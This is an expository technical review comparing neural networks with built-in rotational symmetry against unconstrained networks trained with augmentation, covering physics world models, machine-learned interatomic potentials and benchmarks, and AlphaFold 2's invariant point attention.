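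On small datasets, the equivariant transformer performed far better than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. With augmentation and thousands of passes through the data, the standard transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant one, much as one would expect from the linear regression. On the largest dataset, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still had lower error.

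The second experiment measured that remaining gap. With practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied the training computation $C$ from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations and tried several model sizes at each budget. The lowest achievable errors followed two power laws:

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. The confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the symmetry lowered the error without clearly changing how fast it fell as computation increased. By these formulas, a standard transformer needs about 12 times the computation to match an equivariant one trained with $10^{18}$ operations. The advantage in running time may be much smaller. Two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training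 time, partly because the equivariant code runs many small operations that use the hardware inefficiently.

The best way to use more computation also differs between the two models. Given ten times the computation, the best standard transformer is about twice as large and trains on five times as much data, while the best equivariant one is nearly five times as large and trains on twice as much. According to the fitted laws, the best equivariant model has about a sixtieth of the standard model's parameters at the smallest compute budget and between a quarter and a fifth at the largest. Brehmer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the equivariant operations can express free flight with very few parameters, whereas collisions require a large network of either kind. The standard transformer's error also fell faster than the equivariant model's as parameters were added (an exponent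 of 0.91 against 0.35), the opposite of what researchers have found for forces between atoms.

These results concern efficiency. They do not show how a model performs on orientations missing from its training data, because the test scenes came from the same simulator settings as the training scenes.

### Why the relative error cannot depend on the angle

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, studied that case by training small networks on only a quarter-turn of orientations. The main models have two parts. An encoder $E$ turns a scene $s$ into a list of numbers, its latent $z = E(s)$. A predictor $f$ takes the latent and an action $a$, such as a push, and predicts $z'$, the latent of the next scene. The relative error compares the size of the mistakes with the size of the true changes:

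$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum_i \|f(z_i, a_i) - z'_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|z'_i - z_i\|^2}$$

A model that always predicts no change scores exactly 1.

Suppose that rotating a scene by $g$ multiplies its latent by a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that $E(gs) = \rho(g)E(s)$, and that the predictor is equivariant too, so that $f(\rho(g)z, ga) = \rho(g)f(z,a)$. Suppose also that $\rho(g)$ is orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths. If every test example turns by $g$, each term in the numerator becomes

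$$\|\rho(g)f(z,a) - \rho(g)z'\|^2 = \|f(z,a) - z'\|^2$$

The terms in the denominator are unchanged for the same reason, so the relative error is the same at every orientation. The proof does not depend on the weights, so it holds before, during and after training. It does require that the rotated example could really happen.

Wang meets the conditions with Vector Neurons, layers whose basic units are 2D or 3D vectors rather than single numbers, and with similar equivariant layers for the 3D encoder. A linear layer adds up multiples of whole vectors and never mixes their coordinates, so rotating the inputs rotates the outputs. If one prediction step is equivariant, sixteen in a row are too. Mistakes still accumulate over those steps, but they accumulate equally at every angle.

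### Training on a quarter-turn

The theorem already determines the constrained model's result, so a measured ratio of 1.00 between unfamiliar and familiar orientations only confirms that the code is correct. Measurements of ordinary networks given the same data are the informative ones.

One test used PushT, a simulator in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and another used 3D point clouds moved by an artificial rule. Without augmentation, the ordinary network's median error at the worst unfamiliar orientation, over five runs, was 12.7 times its error at familiar orientations in PushT (range 9.8 to 15.2) and 17.2 times in the 3D test (range 8.1 to 23.2). The ordinary network had 4.5 times as many parameters as the constrained one in PushT and 7.4 times as many in the 3D test.

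The PushT figure needs care because, in the run Wang reports in detail, the ordinary network scored 1.14 even at familiar orientations, which is worse than predicting no change. A version that predicts positions directly, without a latent, gives a cleaner comparison. Its error rose about 16-fold at new angles, from 0.017 to 0.27. In a breakdown by quantity, predictions of the pusher's position remained usable at new angles because its motion is nearly linear and extrapolates well, but the error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33.

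Recordings of a real robot arm gave a similar result. Wang trained networks on movements from 40 episodes in which the gripper mostly pointed down, then tested them on held-out recordings rotated in all directions. The error of an ordinary network grew 11-fold, while that of the constrained network stayed constant. Nobody ran the robot at those angles, so the result depends on the rotated recordings being valid.

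### Adding part or all of the missing rotations

To test augmentation, Wang used a simpler task in which networks predict the next state directly. The constrained network had about 3,500 parameters and the ordinary one about 20,000. The table gives the ordinary network's error at unfamiliar orientations divided by its error at familiar ones. In 2D, the angle is the length of the arc from which the program drew its rotations. In 3D, it is the largest turn allowed about any axis, so 180° includes every rotation.

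| Rotations in training | Error ratio, 2D | Error ratio, 3D |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67 | 951 |
| Up to 90° | 119 | 38 |
| Up to 135° | not tested | 2.10 |
| Up to 180° | 23 | 1.46 |
| Up to 270° | 2.9 | not applicable |
| Up to 360° | 1.06 | not applicable |

Augmentation over the whole group therefore came close to the constrained network's ratio of 1.00. The starting ratios of 67 and 951 come from this simpler task, so they are not comparable with the earlier 12.7 and 17.2. The 90° arc in 2D did not help because it covers only orientations already in the training data. Other partial coverage helped, but the network did not generalise reliably to the missing angles.

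Enlarging the network and the dataset did not bring error at the missing angles down to the level at covered angles either. Wang kept coverage at half the circle in 2D and at turns of up to 90° in 3D, then increased the number of scenes 16-fold and enlarged the ordinary network until it had about 300 times as many parameters as the constrained one. In 2D, the ratio of the two errors rose from 30 for the smallest network and dataset to 49 for the largest. The ratio can rise even if predictions at the missing angles improve, as long as error at the covered angles falls faster. In 3D, the ratio stayed between 41 and 106. Every run had the same 2,000 training steps, so the experiment did not test the effect of longer training.

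Sometimes the training data already include many orientations without augmentation. Swirling fluid contains similar structures facing many ways, and *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that image networks trained to sharpen coarse pictures of turbulence became closer to equivariant with more training samples. The effect was weaker for flow near a wall, where one direction is special.

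Even with full coverage, augmentation gave only approximate symmetry. Wang compared the prediction for a rotated input with the rotated prediction for the original. For the ordinary network, the largest difference among the rotations tested was 8% of the output's size in 2D and 5% in 3D. For the constrained network, it was less than one part in a million, which is rounding error.

A difference of a few per cent is unimportant for many uses, and the stronger argument for the constraint is that its behaviour is known in advance. *Certified World Models* (2026), a companion paper, found that augmentation can match an exactly symmetric model on average error. However, confirming that augmentation has worked requires testing the held-out cases, while for the symmetric model it is enough to check the few basic transformations that generate all the others.

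Methods applied at test time fell in between. Averaging an ordinary network over the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, during both training and prediction, reduced the ratio to 1.16 but made prediction 85 times slower. Aligning each shape with its principal axes first gave a ratio of 1.00 with little extra computation. But the axes become ambiguous for shapes that spread almost equally in two directions, and the symmetry is less exact near those cases.

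### A constant error can still be large

The theorem says nothing about how large the error is. Wang trained the 3D point-cloud models on increasing numbers of examples from the same quarter-turn, with 600 training steps each time:

| Training examples | Constrained, any orientation | Ordinary, familiar orientations | Ordinary, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
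| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the constrained model's error was 0.43 at every orientation, which is better than predicting no change but far from accurate. The ordinary model had about half that error on familiar orientations, so a user who never encounters new angles would do better without the constraint.

More training on the same quarter-turn helped the ordinary model only up to a point. With a fixed number of passes through the data instead of a fixed number of steps, its error over all orientations fell to about 0.6 at 2,048 examples, then rose to 0.96 at 8,192. When trained on enough examples with rotations from the whole group, the ordinary model had a lower error than the constrained model.

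The constrained model's weakness on familiar orientations came partly from its particular design. In a scene where two objects turn each other, its error was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary network. The rule for turning involves a cross product, which respects rotation but which basic Vector Neuron layers cannot compute. Adding it closed a median of 25% of the gap. The encoder had also been discarding details that the predictor needed. When Wang bypassed it and gave the predictor every point of each shape, the error dropped to about 0.003 and was the same at every angle. This error is measured in the points rather than the latent, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, but it shows that exact symmetry and an accurate fit are compatible.

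The artificial worlds also favoured the constrained model because Wang built them from the same kinds of symmetric operation as the model. This choice does not affect the constant ratio, but it may affect the size of the error.

### A planner that breaks the symmetry

People use models like these to choose actions, and a guarantee about their predictions extends to the actions only if the rest of the system has the same symmetry. In PushT, a planner had to turn the block to a target angle. It drew many random sequences of pushes, used the model to predict their results, kept the best and drew new sequences near them. After each push, it planned again from the new state.

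Wang rotated the planner's random pushes with the scene and set the same limit on their strength in every direction. Wang then ran each of 48 tasks in its familiar orientation and in rotated versions. With the constrained model, the average final error was 7.28 degrees at every orientation, and no task's error differed by more than 0.00005 degrees between orientations. With the ordinary model, unfamiliar orientations added an average of 3.68 degrees to the error (95% interval 1.49 to 6.02).

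The original planner limited the horizontal and vertical parts of each push separately. The permitted pushes form a square, which looks the same only after quarter-turns, so a strong push available in one orientation may be forbidden in another. With this planner, the constrained model's results on individual tasks differed by up to 34 degrees between orientations. The average difference was close to zero (−0.71 degrees, interval −2.76 to 1.01), so the planner had not introduced a clear bias. But equal results across orientations were no longer guaranteed for each task, even though the model was still exactly equivariant.

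Augmentation also helped in a control test with 3D shapes. Without augmentation, the ordinary model's final error at new orientations was 1.40 times its error at familiar ones. Augmentation reduced this ratio to 1.07 (interval 1.01 to 1.12). The constrained model's ratio was 1.00.

### A world with a preferred direction

PushT is symmetric only away from the walls of its square arena, and Wang kept to the interior. To see what happens when the symmetry does not hold, Wang added to the 3D world a force-like term that squeezes every shape along one fixed axis. No equivariant network can represent this term, because the axis does not turn with the shape. The test also needed newly simulated examples, since rotated copies of old ones would have the wrong labels.

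In 24 of 25 combinations of squeeze strength and training-set size, the constrained model had the lower median error over all orientations, and the remaining combination was close to a tie. With only five runs per combination, no individual difference was statistically significant. The advantage also became much less useful as the squeeze grew. With 512 examples and the strongest squeeze, the constrained model had an error of 0.84 and the ordinary one 0.94, so neither was much better than predicting no change.

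In that comparison, the ordinary network had again trained on only a quarter-turn. In a separate 3D experiment, both models trained on turns of up to 90° about any axis and were tested within that range. Under the strongest squeeze, the constrained model's error was 0.057, compared with 0.0006 for the ordinary network. A false symmetry therefore makes a model much less accurate when the data already cover the orientations that matter.

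Wang also tried a compromise that adds an unconstrained network to the constrained one and penalises the size of the unconstrained network's output. With a heavy penalty, the error under the strongest squeeze fell to 0.014, and error at unfamiliar orientations was about twice that at familiar ones. With a penalty a hundred times lighter, the error under the strongest squeeze fell to 0.0001, but error at unfamiliar orientations was between 10 and 38 times that at familiar ones, depending on the strength of the squeeze.

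## Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate a molecule or a crystal by calculating the force on every atom, moving each atom a little, and repeating. Density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces but is too slow for large systems or long simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential is trained on density functional theory calculations and predicts nearly the same forces in a small fraction of the computing time.

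The symmetries of this task are exact, and the largest datasets contain tens of millions of molecules. Building in the symmetry roughly halved the error for colliding blocks without clearly changing the scaling exponent. One large comparison found that for atoms it changes the exponent as well, which would make the advantage grow with computation.

### Why energy stays the same and forces turn

The input is a list of atoms, each with a chemical element and a position $r_i$. The outputs are the energy $V$ of the whole arrangement and the force on each atom, which is the direction and rate at which the energy falls as that atom moves:

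$$f_j(r) = -\frac{\partial V(r)}{\partial r_j}$$

Rotating a molecule in empty space does not change its energy, so $V(Rr) = V(r)$ for every rotation $R$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $r_j$ gives $R^\top f_j(Rr) = f_j(r)$. Since $R R^\top$ is the identity, it follows that

$$f_j(Rr) = R f_j(r)$$

The energy is therefore invariant and the forces are equivariant. Shifting or reflecting the whole molecule, or listing its atoms in a different order, also leaves the energy unchanged.

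Most models for this task are message-passing networks. Each atom carries a list of numbers, its features, and each layer updates them by combining messages from the atoms within a cutoff distance. Using only differences between positions takes care of shifts, and averaging the messages takes care of the order of the atoms. Whether the network respects rotation depends on what goes into the messages. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four designs:

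- An unconstrained network feeds the raw coordinates of the vector between two atoms into ordinary layers.
- GemNet-OC uses distances, the angles between bonds and the twist along chains of four atoms, none of which rotation can change.
- EGNN carries vectors alongside its ordinary features. Like Vector Neurons, it combines them only by adding up multiples of whole vectors, here with multipliers calculated from lengths.
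- eSEN also carries features of higher order.

A feature of order $\ell$ is a set of $2\ell+1$ numbers that a rotation mixes among themselves in a fixed way. An order-0 feature is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, and an order-1 feature is a vector. An order-2 feature has five numbers and can describe how an atom's neighbours are spread along different axes. For example, if an atom has two identical neighbours on opposite sides, the vectors to them sum to zero, but their order-2 features do not cancel.

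Multiplying lower-order features produces higher-order ones. Two vectors have nine products of coordinates, which split into one invariant number (the dot product), three numbers that rotate as a vector (the cross product) and five numbers of order 2. Such products generally require a lot of computation. eSEN reduces this by rotating the features of each pair of atoms until the line between the atoms points along a fixed axis, where most of the terms vanish. It then applies ordinary linear layers and rotates the result back.

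### How fast the error falls

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained all four networks on 34 million electrically neutral molecules, about 920 million atoms in total, using each molecule once. They tested the networks on 27,000 other molecules from the same collection. They trained each network in a range of sizes, up to the largest that fitted in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), and recorded the number of arithmetic operations and the hours of GPU time. For each amount of compute, they took the lowest error that any size had reached.

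The table gives the resulting scaling exponents. The last column is calculated from the first. If error is proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$, halving it takes $2^{1/\gamma}$ times the computation.

| Network | Exponent, operations | Exponent, GPU-hours | Exponent, data | Exponent, parameters | Extra operations to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 132-fold |
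| EGNN | 0.173 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 5.6-fold |

Under the fitted laws, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times eSEN's at $10^{16}$ operations and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. The 95% confidence intervals for the operation exponents are narrow and do not overlap, but they come from resampling the fitted points, so they do not account for uncertainty about the design or tuning of the networks.

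The data and parameter exponents come from a separate fit, in which the error is a sum of one term that shrinks with the number of parameters $N$ and another that shrinks with the number of training atoms $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad C \approx 3\kappa N D$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of operations per parameter for each atom in one pass through the network. The factor of 3 appears because calculating the gradient takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Choosing the best $N$ and $D$ for a fixed $C$ gives an exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. This is 0.146 for the unconstrained network and 0.392 for eSEN, close to the direct measurements. In all four networks, the best use of extra computation is to enlarge the model and the dataset in about equal proportion.

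The value of $\kappa$ is 2.3 for the unconstrained network and 74 for eSEN, so parameter counts are a poor measure of compute. The largest eSEN model had 3.7 million parameters and the largest unconstrained one had 79 million, yet eSEN needed about 1.5 times as many operations for a full pass through the data. The formula gives an error of about 0.05 for this eSEN model and 0.40 for the unconstrained one.

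As with the colliding blocks, operation counts can make constrained networks look too good, because these networks use the hardware less efficiently. When compute is measured in GPU-hours, the exponents are closer together but in the same order. After 10 GPU-hours, the fitted laws give an error of 0.46 for the unconstrained network and 0.13 for eSEN.

### Rotated copies, penalties and repeated data

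An unconstrained network might catch up if training encouraged the symmetry more strongly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested this with a soft penalty, which adds the average error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the error on the original. The penalty is therefore close to ordinary augmentation. Each training step takes about six times the computation because the network processes six versions of each molecule.

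The penalty raised the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.40 but lowered the parameter exponent from 0.28 to 0.25. The two changes nearly cancelled, and the exponent for computation was 0.147, almost the same as without the penalty. The network reached any given error later and improved no faster afterwards. This result applies to one form of penalty at one weight. Another form, which penalised changes under infinitesimal rotations, made training unstable.

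Augmentation was much more useful when data were scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept 1% of the molecules and trained for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network overfitted and its error stopped following a power law. Random rotations restored the original exponent of 0.14, so in this experiment a rotated copy helped about as much as a new molecule. eSEN, trained on the same 1%, had an exponent of 0.38. The augmented network's fitted error was 1.3 times eSEN's at $10^{15}$ operations and about 4 times eSEN's at $10^{17}$.

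Removing more structure worsened the results. A message-passing network that was sensitive to shifts had a higher error, and a plain transformer given the raw coordinates of all atoms learned almost nothing. Even the "unconstrained" network in the table therefore has several useful rules built in.

### How much error comes from imperfect symmetry

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, used augmentation to train networks without exact rotational symmetry and measured how much of the remaining error came from broken symmetry.

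Take a molecule $x$, rotate it by $T$, run the network $f$ and rotate the predicted forces back. An equivariant network gives the same answer for every $T$. For any other network the answers vary around an average $\mu(x)$, which is itself exactly equivariant. With squared error and $n$ output numbers, the loss splits into two parts, much as in Elesedy and Zaidi's analysis of linear regression:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(x) - y\|^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|T^{-1}f(Tx) - \mu(x)\|^2}_{\text{error from broken symmetry}}$$

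Shen and colleagues trained EScAIP, a network that predicts forces, on 950,000 examples. The share of the loss due to broken symmetry fell to 0.1% within 10,000 steps, before the first pass through the data ended. It later rose to 0.3% and ended at 0.006%. The early drop happened at about the same step for models of 1 to 6 million parameters and for much smaller datasets. But with 500 or 5,000 examples, the error from broken symmetry grew again as training continued.

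EScAIP is almost equivariant by design, so the force-field result is less general than it looks. All of the network's internal features are invariant, and only the last layer can break the symmetry. That layer calculates the x, y and z components of a force with three separate sets of weights. If the three sets are equal, the network is exactly equivariant, so all it has to learn about rotation is to make them equal.

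VoxMol is a better test because its internal features are neither invariant nor equivariant. It is an ordinary 3D convolutional network that removes noise from voxel (3D pixel) images of molecules. The share of its error that came from broken symmetry fell from 80% to about 2% within 10,000 training steps, but was back at 5% to 10% after 50,000. A transformer that generates protein backbones showed a similar early drop.

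Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and barely in others. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature was about a thousand times lower for the symmetry part of EScAIP's loss than for the rest, and about ten times lower for VoxMol's.

From this, Shen and colleagues argue that unconstrained models may reach a lower error per GPU-hour. Earlier studies found equivariant networks 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code was less optimised, and cutting the loss by 2% would not make up for that. The argument is conditional because Shen and colleagues did not train equivariant networks for the same number of GPU-hours.

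### Whether the two results conflict

Test-time averaging removes nearly all of the error from broken symmetry, but it barely improved Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained networks, and the small gain levelled off at around 32 rotations. Their networks had therefore also learned the symmetry quite well, and removing the remaining symmetry error could not close the eightfold gap.

The disagreement is about what a small symmetry error implies. Shen and colleagues treat this error as an estimate of what a symmetric model would gain if it were equally efficient. But $\mu(x)$ is the average of an unconstrained network's predictions, and a network with the symmetry built into every layer can have a much lower error of its own. Full augmentation and constraint had to agree in the linear regression because it had only one best symmetric predictor, whereas two symmetric neural networks can differ greatly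 in accuracy.

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN are all exactly equivariant, yet their exponents in the table range from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent differs from the unconstrained network's by only 0.031. Exact symmetry alone therefore cannot explain most of the range. GemNet-OC has no vector features but does better than EGNN, perhaps because its messages describe four atoms at a time, though it also had a longer cutoff distance. The networks also differ in depth and tuning.

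Comparing two versions of eSEN removes many of these differences. Increasing the highest order of its features from 2 to 4 raised the exponent from 0.35 to 0.40. Both versions are exactly symmetric, so this is evidence for richer geometric features rather than for symmetry itself. The higher-order version started from a higher error and, based on the rounded fits, overtakes the lower-order version only at several hundred times $10^{15}$ operations, near the top of the range tested.

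Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that a molecule of $n$ atoms has about $3n$ coordinates and that rotation accounts for only three of them, which seems too few to change the exponent so much. A possible explanation is that an equivariant layer applies the symmetry to each atom's surroundings separately. If a molecule contains the same chemical group twice, facing different ways, the layer handles both with the same weights. Augmentation rotates only the whole molecule, so an unconstrained network has to learn from the training data that the two groups are alike. Much of its training could go into learning this, even if the network ends up nearly symmetric under rotations of the whole molecule.

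eSEN did better on GPU-hours in the one direct comparison, but that comparison was with a simple unconstrained network. Better unconstrained designs exist, and public benchmarks are the place to compare them.

### A reference frame for every atom

Canonicalisation allows a cleaner test, because the same network can run with or without the symmetry. The version used earlier for point clouds turned a whole object to a standard pose. In *local* canonicalisation, each atom $i$ gets its own set of axes, written as a rotation $R_i$, which a small network predicts from the positions of its neighbours. The main network then works with coordinates measured along those axes. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, write the update of atom $i$'s features as

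$$f_i \leftarrow \bigoplus_{j} \phi\big(\rho(R_i R_j^{-1})\, f_j,\; R_i(x_i - x_j)\big)$$

where $\bigoplus$ combines the messages from all neighbours $j$, $\phi$ is any ordinary network and $\rho$ translates features from atom $j$'s axes to atom $i$'s. If the molecule turns by $g$, each $R_i$ becomes $R_i g^{-1}$ and each $x_i - x_j$ becomes $g(x_i - x_j)$. The $g$ cancels in both places, so $\phi$ receives exactly the same numbers as before. To predict a vector, the network turns its output back with $R_i^{-1}$.

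The method is fast because $\phi$ needs no special operations. On QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules, Gerhartz and colleagues' network trained four to five times faster than Equiformer, a widely used equivariant transformer. Equiformer was more accurate on all four properties they compared, though only slightly on one.

To compare built-in symmetry with augmentation, Gerhartz and colleagues kept the architecture and training settings the same but gave every atom in a molecule the same random axes, which amounts to rotating the molecule at random. They varied the amount of training data and predicted two properties, the size of the dipole moment and the energy of the lowest empty electron orbital. For both, error fell faster with more data when the symmetry was built in, but with little data the augmented network was sometimes more accurate.

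The faster improvement supports the view that symmetry itself affects the exponent, since little else differed between the two versions. The result for small datasets is more surprising, because people usually recommend constraint when data are scarce. Gerhartz and colleagues do not explain it, but say that earlier work with a different architecture and dataset found the same. This evidence is limited because it covers only two properties of small molecules, neither of which is a force.

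### Which rules augmentation can teach

Rotation is only one of the rules that atoms obey. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each rule from data. They assumed that energies change appreciably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre). If the farthest important neighbour is 4 ångströms away, covering all its possible directions at that resolution takes

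$$\frac{4\pi\,(4)^2}{(0.1)^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

rotated copies. The other rules range from trivial to impossible:

| Rule | Copies needed per structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reversing all coordinates) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1 million |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | $30! \approx 2.7 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Conservation of energy | no simple augmentation exists |

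Twenty thousand is less demanding than it seems, because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. These estimates match design practice, since nearly all modern models build in symmetry under shifts and reordering, while several learn rotational symmetry from the data.

Models do not always learn inversion symmetry, even though it is the easiest rule to learn. Some networks that are exactly equivariant to rotation leave out inversion to save computation. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) measured the part of a crystal's predicted stress that inversion symmetry requires to be zero. This part was 0.15 for one eSEN model and 0.30 for PET-OAM-XL, a large unconstrained model, but no more than rounding error for the MACE and GRACE families. Training on more data did not reliably remove it.

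### Forces that conserve energy

A model can predict the energy and differentiate it to get the forces, as in the definition at the start, or it can output the three force components for each atom directly, which is two to three times faster and saves memory. Differentiation is an architectural constraint, because it guarantees that the forces conserve energy whatever the weights are. With direct forces, a group of atoms could move around a closed loop and return with more energy than before. Over many steps, a simulated material could heat up or cool down for no physical reason.

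The condition for conservation involves derivatives. If forces come from an energy, moving atom coordinate $b$ changes force component $a$ by exactly as much as moving $a$ changes force component $b$:

$$\frac{\partial f_a}{\partial r_b} = \frac{\partial f_b}{\partial r_a}$$

Energy conservation requires the forces to satisfy one equation for each pair of coordinates. A structure of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and so 4,005 equations. Training on rotated or shifted copies doesn't teach a model to satisfy them, and checking them all during training takes too much computation. A model that predicts forces directly can therefore learn conservation only approximately, from structures in its data that happen to be close to one another.

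Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, studied how non-conservative forces affect simulations. They advise great care, because users cannot easily detect or correct a violation of energy conservation. They recommend training first on direct forces, which is fast, and then for a shorter period on forces obtained by differentiating the energy. A simulation can then use direct forces for most steps and the slower, conservative forces at intervals to correct the drift, which keeps nearly all of the speed.

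All four networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison predicted forces directly, so their exponents describe this first stage of training, and none of them conserves energy exactly.

Broken rotational symmetry is easier to correct during a simulation. Bigi and colleagues report that randomly reorienting the structure at every time step prevents errors from building up in one direction and adds almost no computation. If a crystal's symmetry is known in advance, averaging the forces over that symmetry restores the symmetry exactly.

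### Which models lead

Matbench Discovery is a public leaderboard for models of inorganic crystals. Half of its combined score is an F1 score for predicting which crystals are stable. A perfect F1 score is 1, and both missed stable crystals and false alarms lower it. Another 40% measures errors in predicted heat conduction, which is calculated from the vibrations of the crystals' atoms, and the remaining 10% measures errors in the crystals' predicted shapes. The table shows selected entries from late November 2026.

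| Place | Model | Rotation built in | Forces | Parameters | F1, stability | Heat-conduction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | yes | from energy | 99 million | 0.935 | 0.081 | 0.913 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | no | from energy | 730 million | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.898 |
| 9 | DPA-4.1-Air-OAM | yes | from energy | 5.15 million | 0.921 | 0.136 | 0.893 |
| 11 | eSEN-30M-OAM | yes | from energy | 30.2 million | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.888 |
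| 19 | ORB v3 | no | from energy | 25.5 million | 0.905 | 0.210 | 0.861 |
| 42 | eqV2 M | yes | direct | 86.6 million | 0.917 | 1.771 | 0.558 |
| 43 | ORB v2 MPA | no | direct | 25.2 million | 0.880 | 1.734 | 0.528 |

The entries for the two DPA-4.1 models are based on *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, which lists the closely related DPA-4-Pro among the models with built-in rotational equivariance.

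EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced in February that PET-OAM-XL, an unconstrained model from the same laboratory as the work of Bigi and colleagues, had reached first place on Matbench Discovery. By May an equivariant model had overtaken it, according to DeepModeling's *DPA4 Tops Matbench Discovery*. The gap in November was still only 0.015, far smaller than the gaps in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiment, so a well-designed unconstrained model can come close to the best equivariant ones.

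DPA-4.1-Air scores almost the same as PET-OAM-XL with about 1/140 of the parameters and the same training data. This does not mean that it runs 140 times faster, because the extra parameters in PET-OAM-XL add almost nothing to its running time. Bigi and colleagues put them in the parts of the network that store information about atoms, which are far fewer than pairs of neighbours. They describe unconstrained models as fast to use but often slower to train, since such models need more passes through the data to learn the symmetries.

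Whether a model conserves energy affects its ranking much more than how it handles rotation. The top 41 models all derive their forces from the energy. eqV2 M, which is equivariant but predicts forces directly, is nearly as good as the leaders at recognising stable crystals, but its error on heat conduction is about 20 times the leader's. Heat conduction depends on how forces change when atoms move slightly, so small inconsistencies between forces matter a great deal. ORB's heat-conduction error fell from 1.734 to 0.210 between versions 2 and 3, when its developers began deriving forces from the energy, although they also added training data. The direct-force models on the list all date from October 2024, and newer ones might do better.

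The leaderboard also tests a shift that rotations cannot produce. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, designed it to resemble a real search for new materials rather than a test on held-out samples of known ones, and the ranking counts only crystals with distinct structure types. The evidence for molecules is weaker. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated their comparison on 4 million structures that included metal complexes, electrolytes and biomolecules, and found exponents of 0.10 for the unconstrained network and 0.30 for eSEN. But the test molecules came from the same mixture as the training molecules, so the result shows that the advantage holds across varied molecules without showing that it extends to unfamiliar chemistry.

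More varied training data made the larger difference for new combinations of elements, which a guarantee about rotation does not cover. The 30-million-parameter eSEN model scores 0.797 on the leaderboard after training on 146,000 materials and 0.888 after training on 6.6 million. That gain of 0.091 is six times the difference between PET-OAM-XL and the leader. It required new quantum-mechanical calculations, because rotating a known compound does not give the energy of a new one.

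## Protein structures from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

Unlike a force model, which starts from known atom positions, a protein structure predictor has to find the positions from the protein's sequence of amino acids (residues). A sequence has no orientation, and biologists accept a predicted structure in any orientation, so rotational symmetry matters only inside the network, at the stage that handles coordinates. DeepMind built the symmetry into that stage in AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, instead learns the symmetry from randomly rotated examples, and it is more accurate than AlphaFold 2.

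### A frame for every residue

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2 as having two stages. The first, the trunk, compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins and produces the pair representation, a table of information about every pair of residues. The second, the structure module, turns this table into a 3D shape.

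The structure module gives each residue $i$ a frame with a rotation $R_i$ and a position $t_i$. A point with coordinates $p$ in that frame lies at $R_i p + t_i$ in the shared coordinates. All frames start with the same position and orientation, and the module moves them in several rounds.

In each round, a step named invariant point attention determines how much each residue uses information from every other. Residue $i$ produces a query point $q_i$ and residue $j$ a key point $k_j$, each in its own frame. The module then measures the distance between them in the shared coordinates:

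$$d_{ij}^2 = \|(R_i q_i + t_i) - (R_j k_j + t_j)\|^2$$

A shorter distance gives a larger attention weight $a_{ij}$. Now rotate the shared coordinates by $Q$ and shift them by $s$. Every $R_i$ becomes $QR_i$ and every $t_i$ becomes $Qt_i + s$. The shift cancels in the subtraction and the rotation preserves length, so the weights stay the same. Residue $i$ then receives a weighted average of value points $v_j$, converted back into its own frame:

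$$o_i = R_i^\top\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}(R_j v_j + t_j) - t_i\Big)$$

The weights sum to 1, so $s$ cancels again, and $Q$ cancels because $R_i^\top Q^\top Q = R_i^\top$. From these unchanged numbers, the module calculates a small movement for each residue and applies it within that residue's frame. Rotating the shared coordinates therefore rotates the predicted structure without changing its shape, whatever the network's weights. Local canonicalisation of molecules uses the same cancellation, but a network calculates its frames from known atoms, whereas here the frames are part of the prediction.

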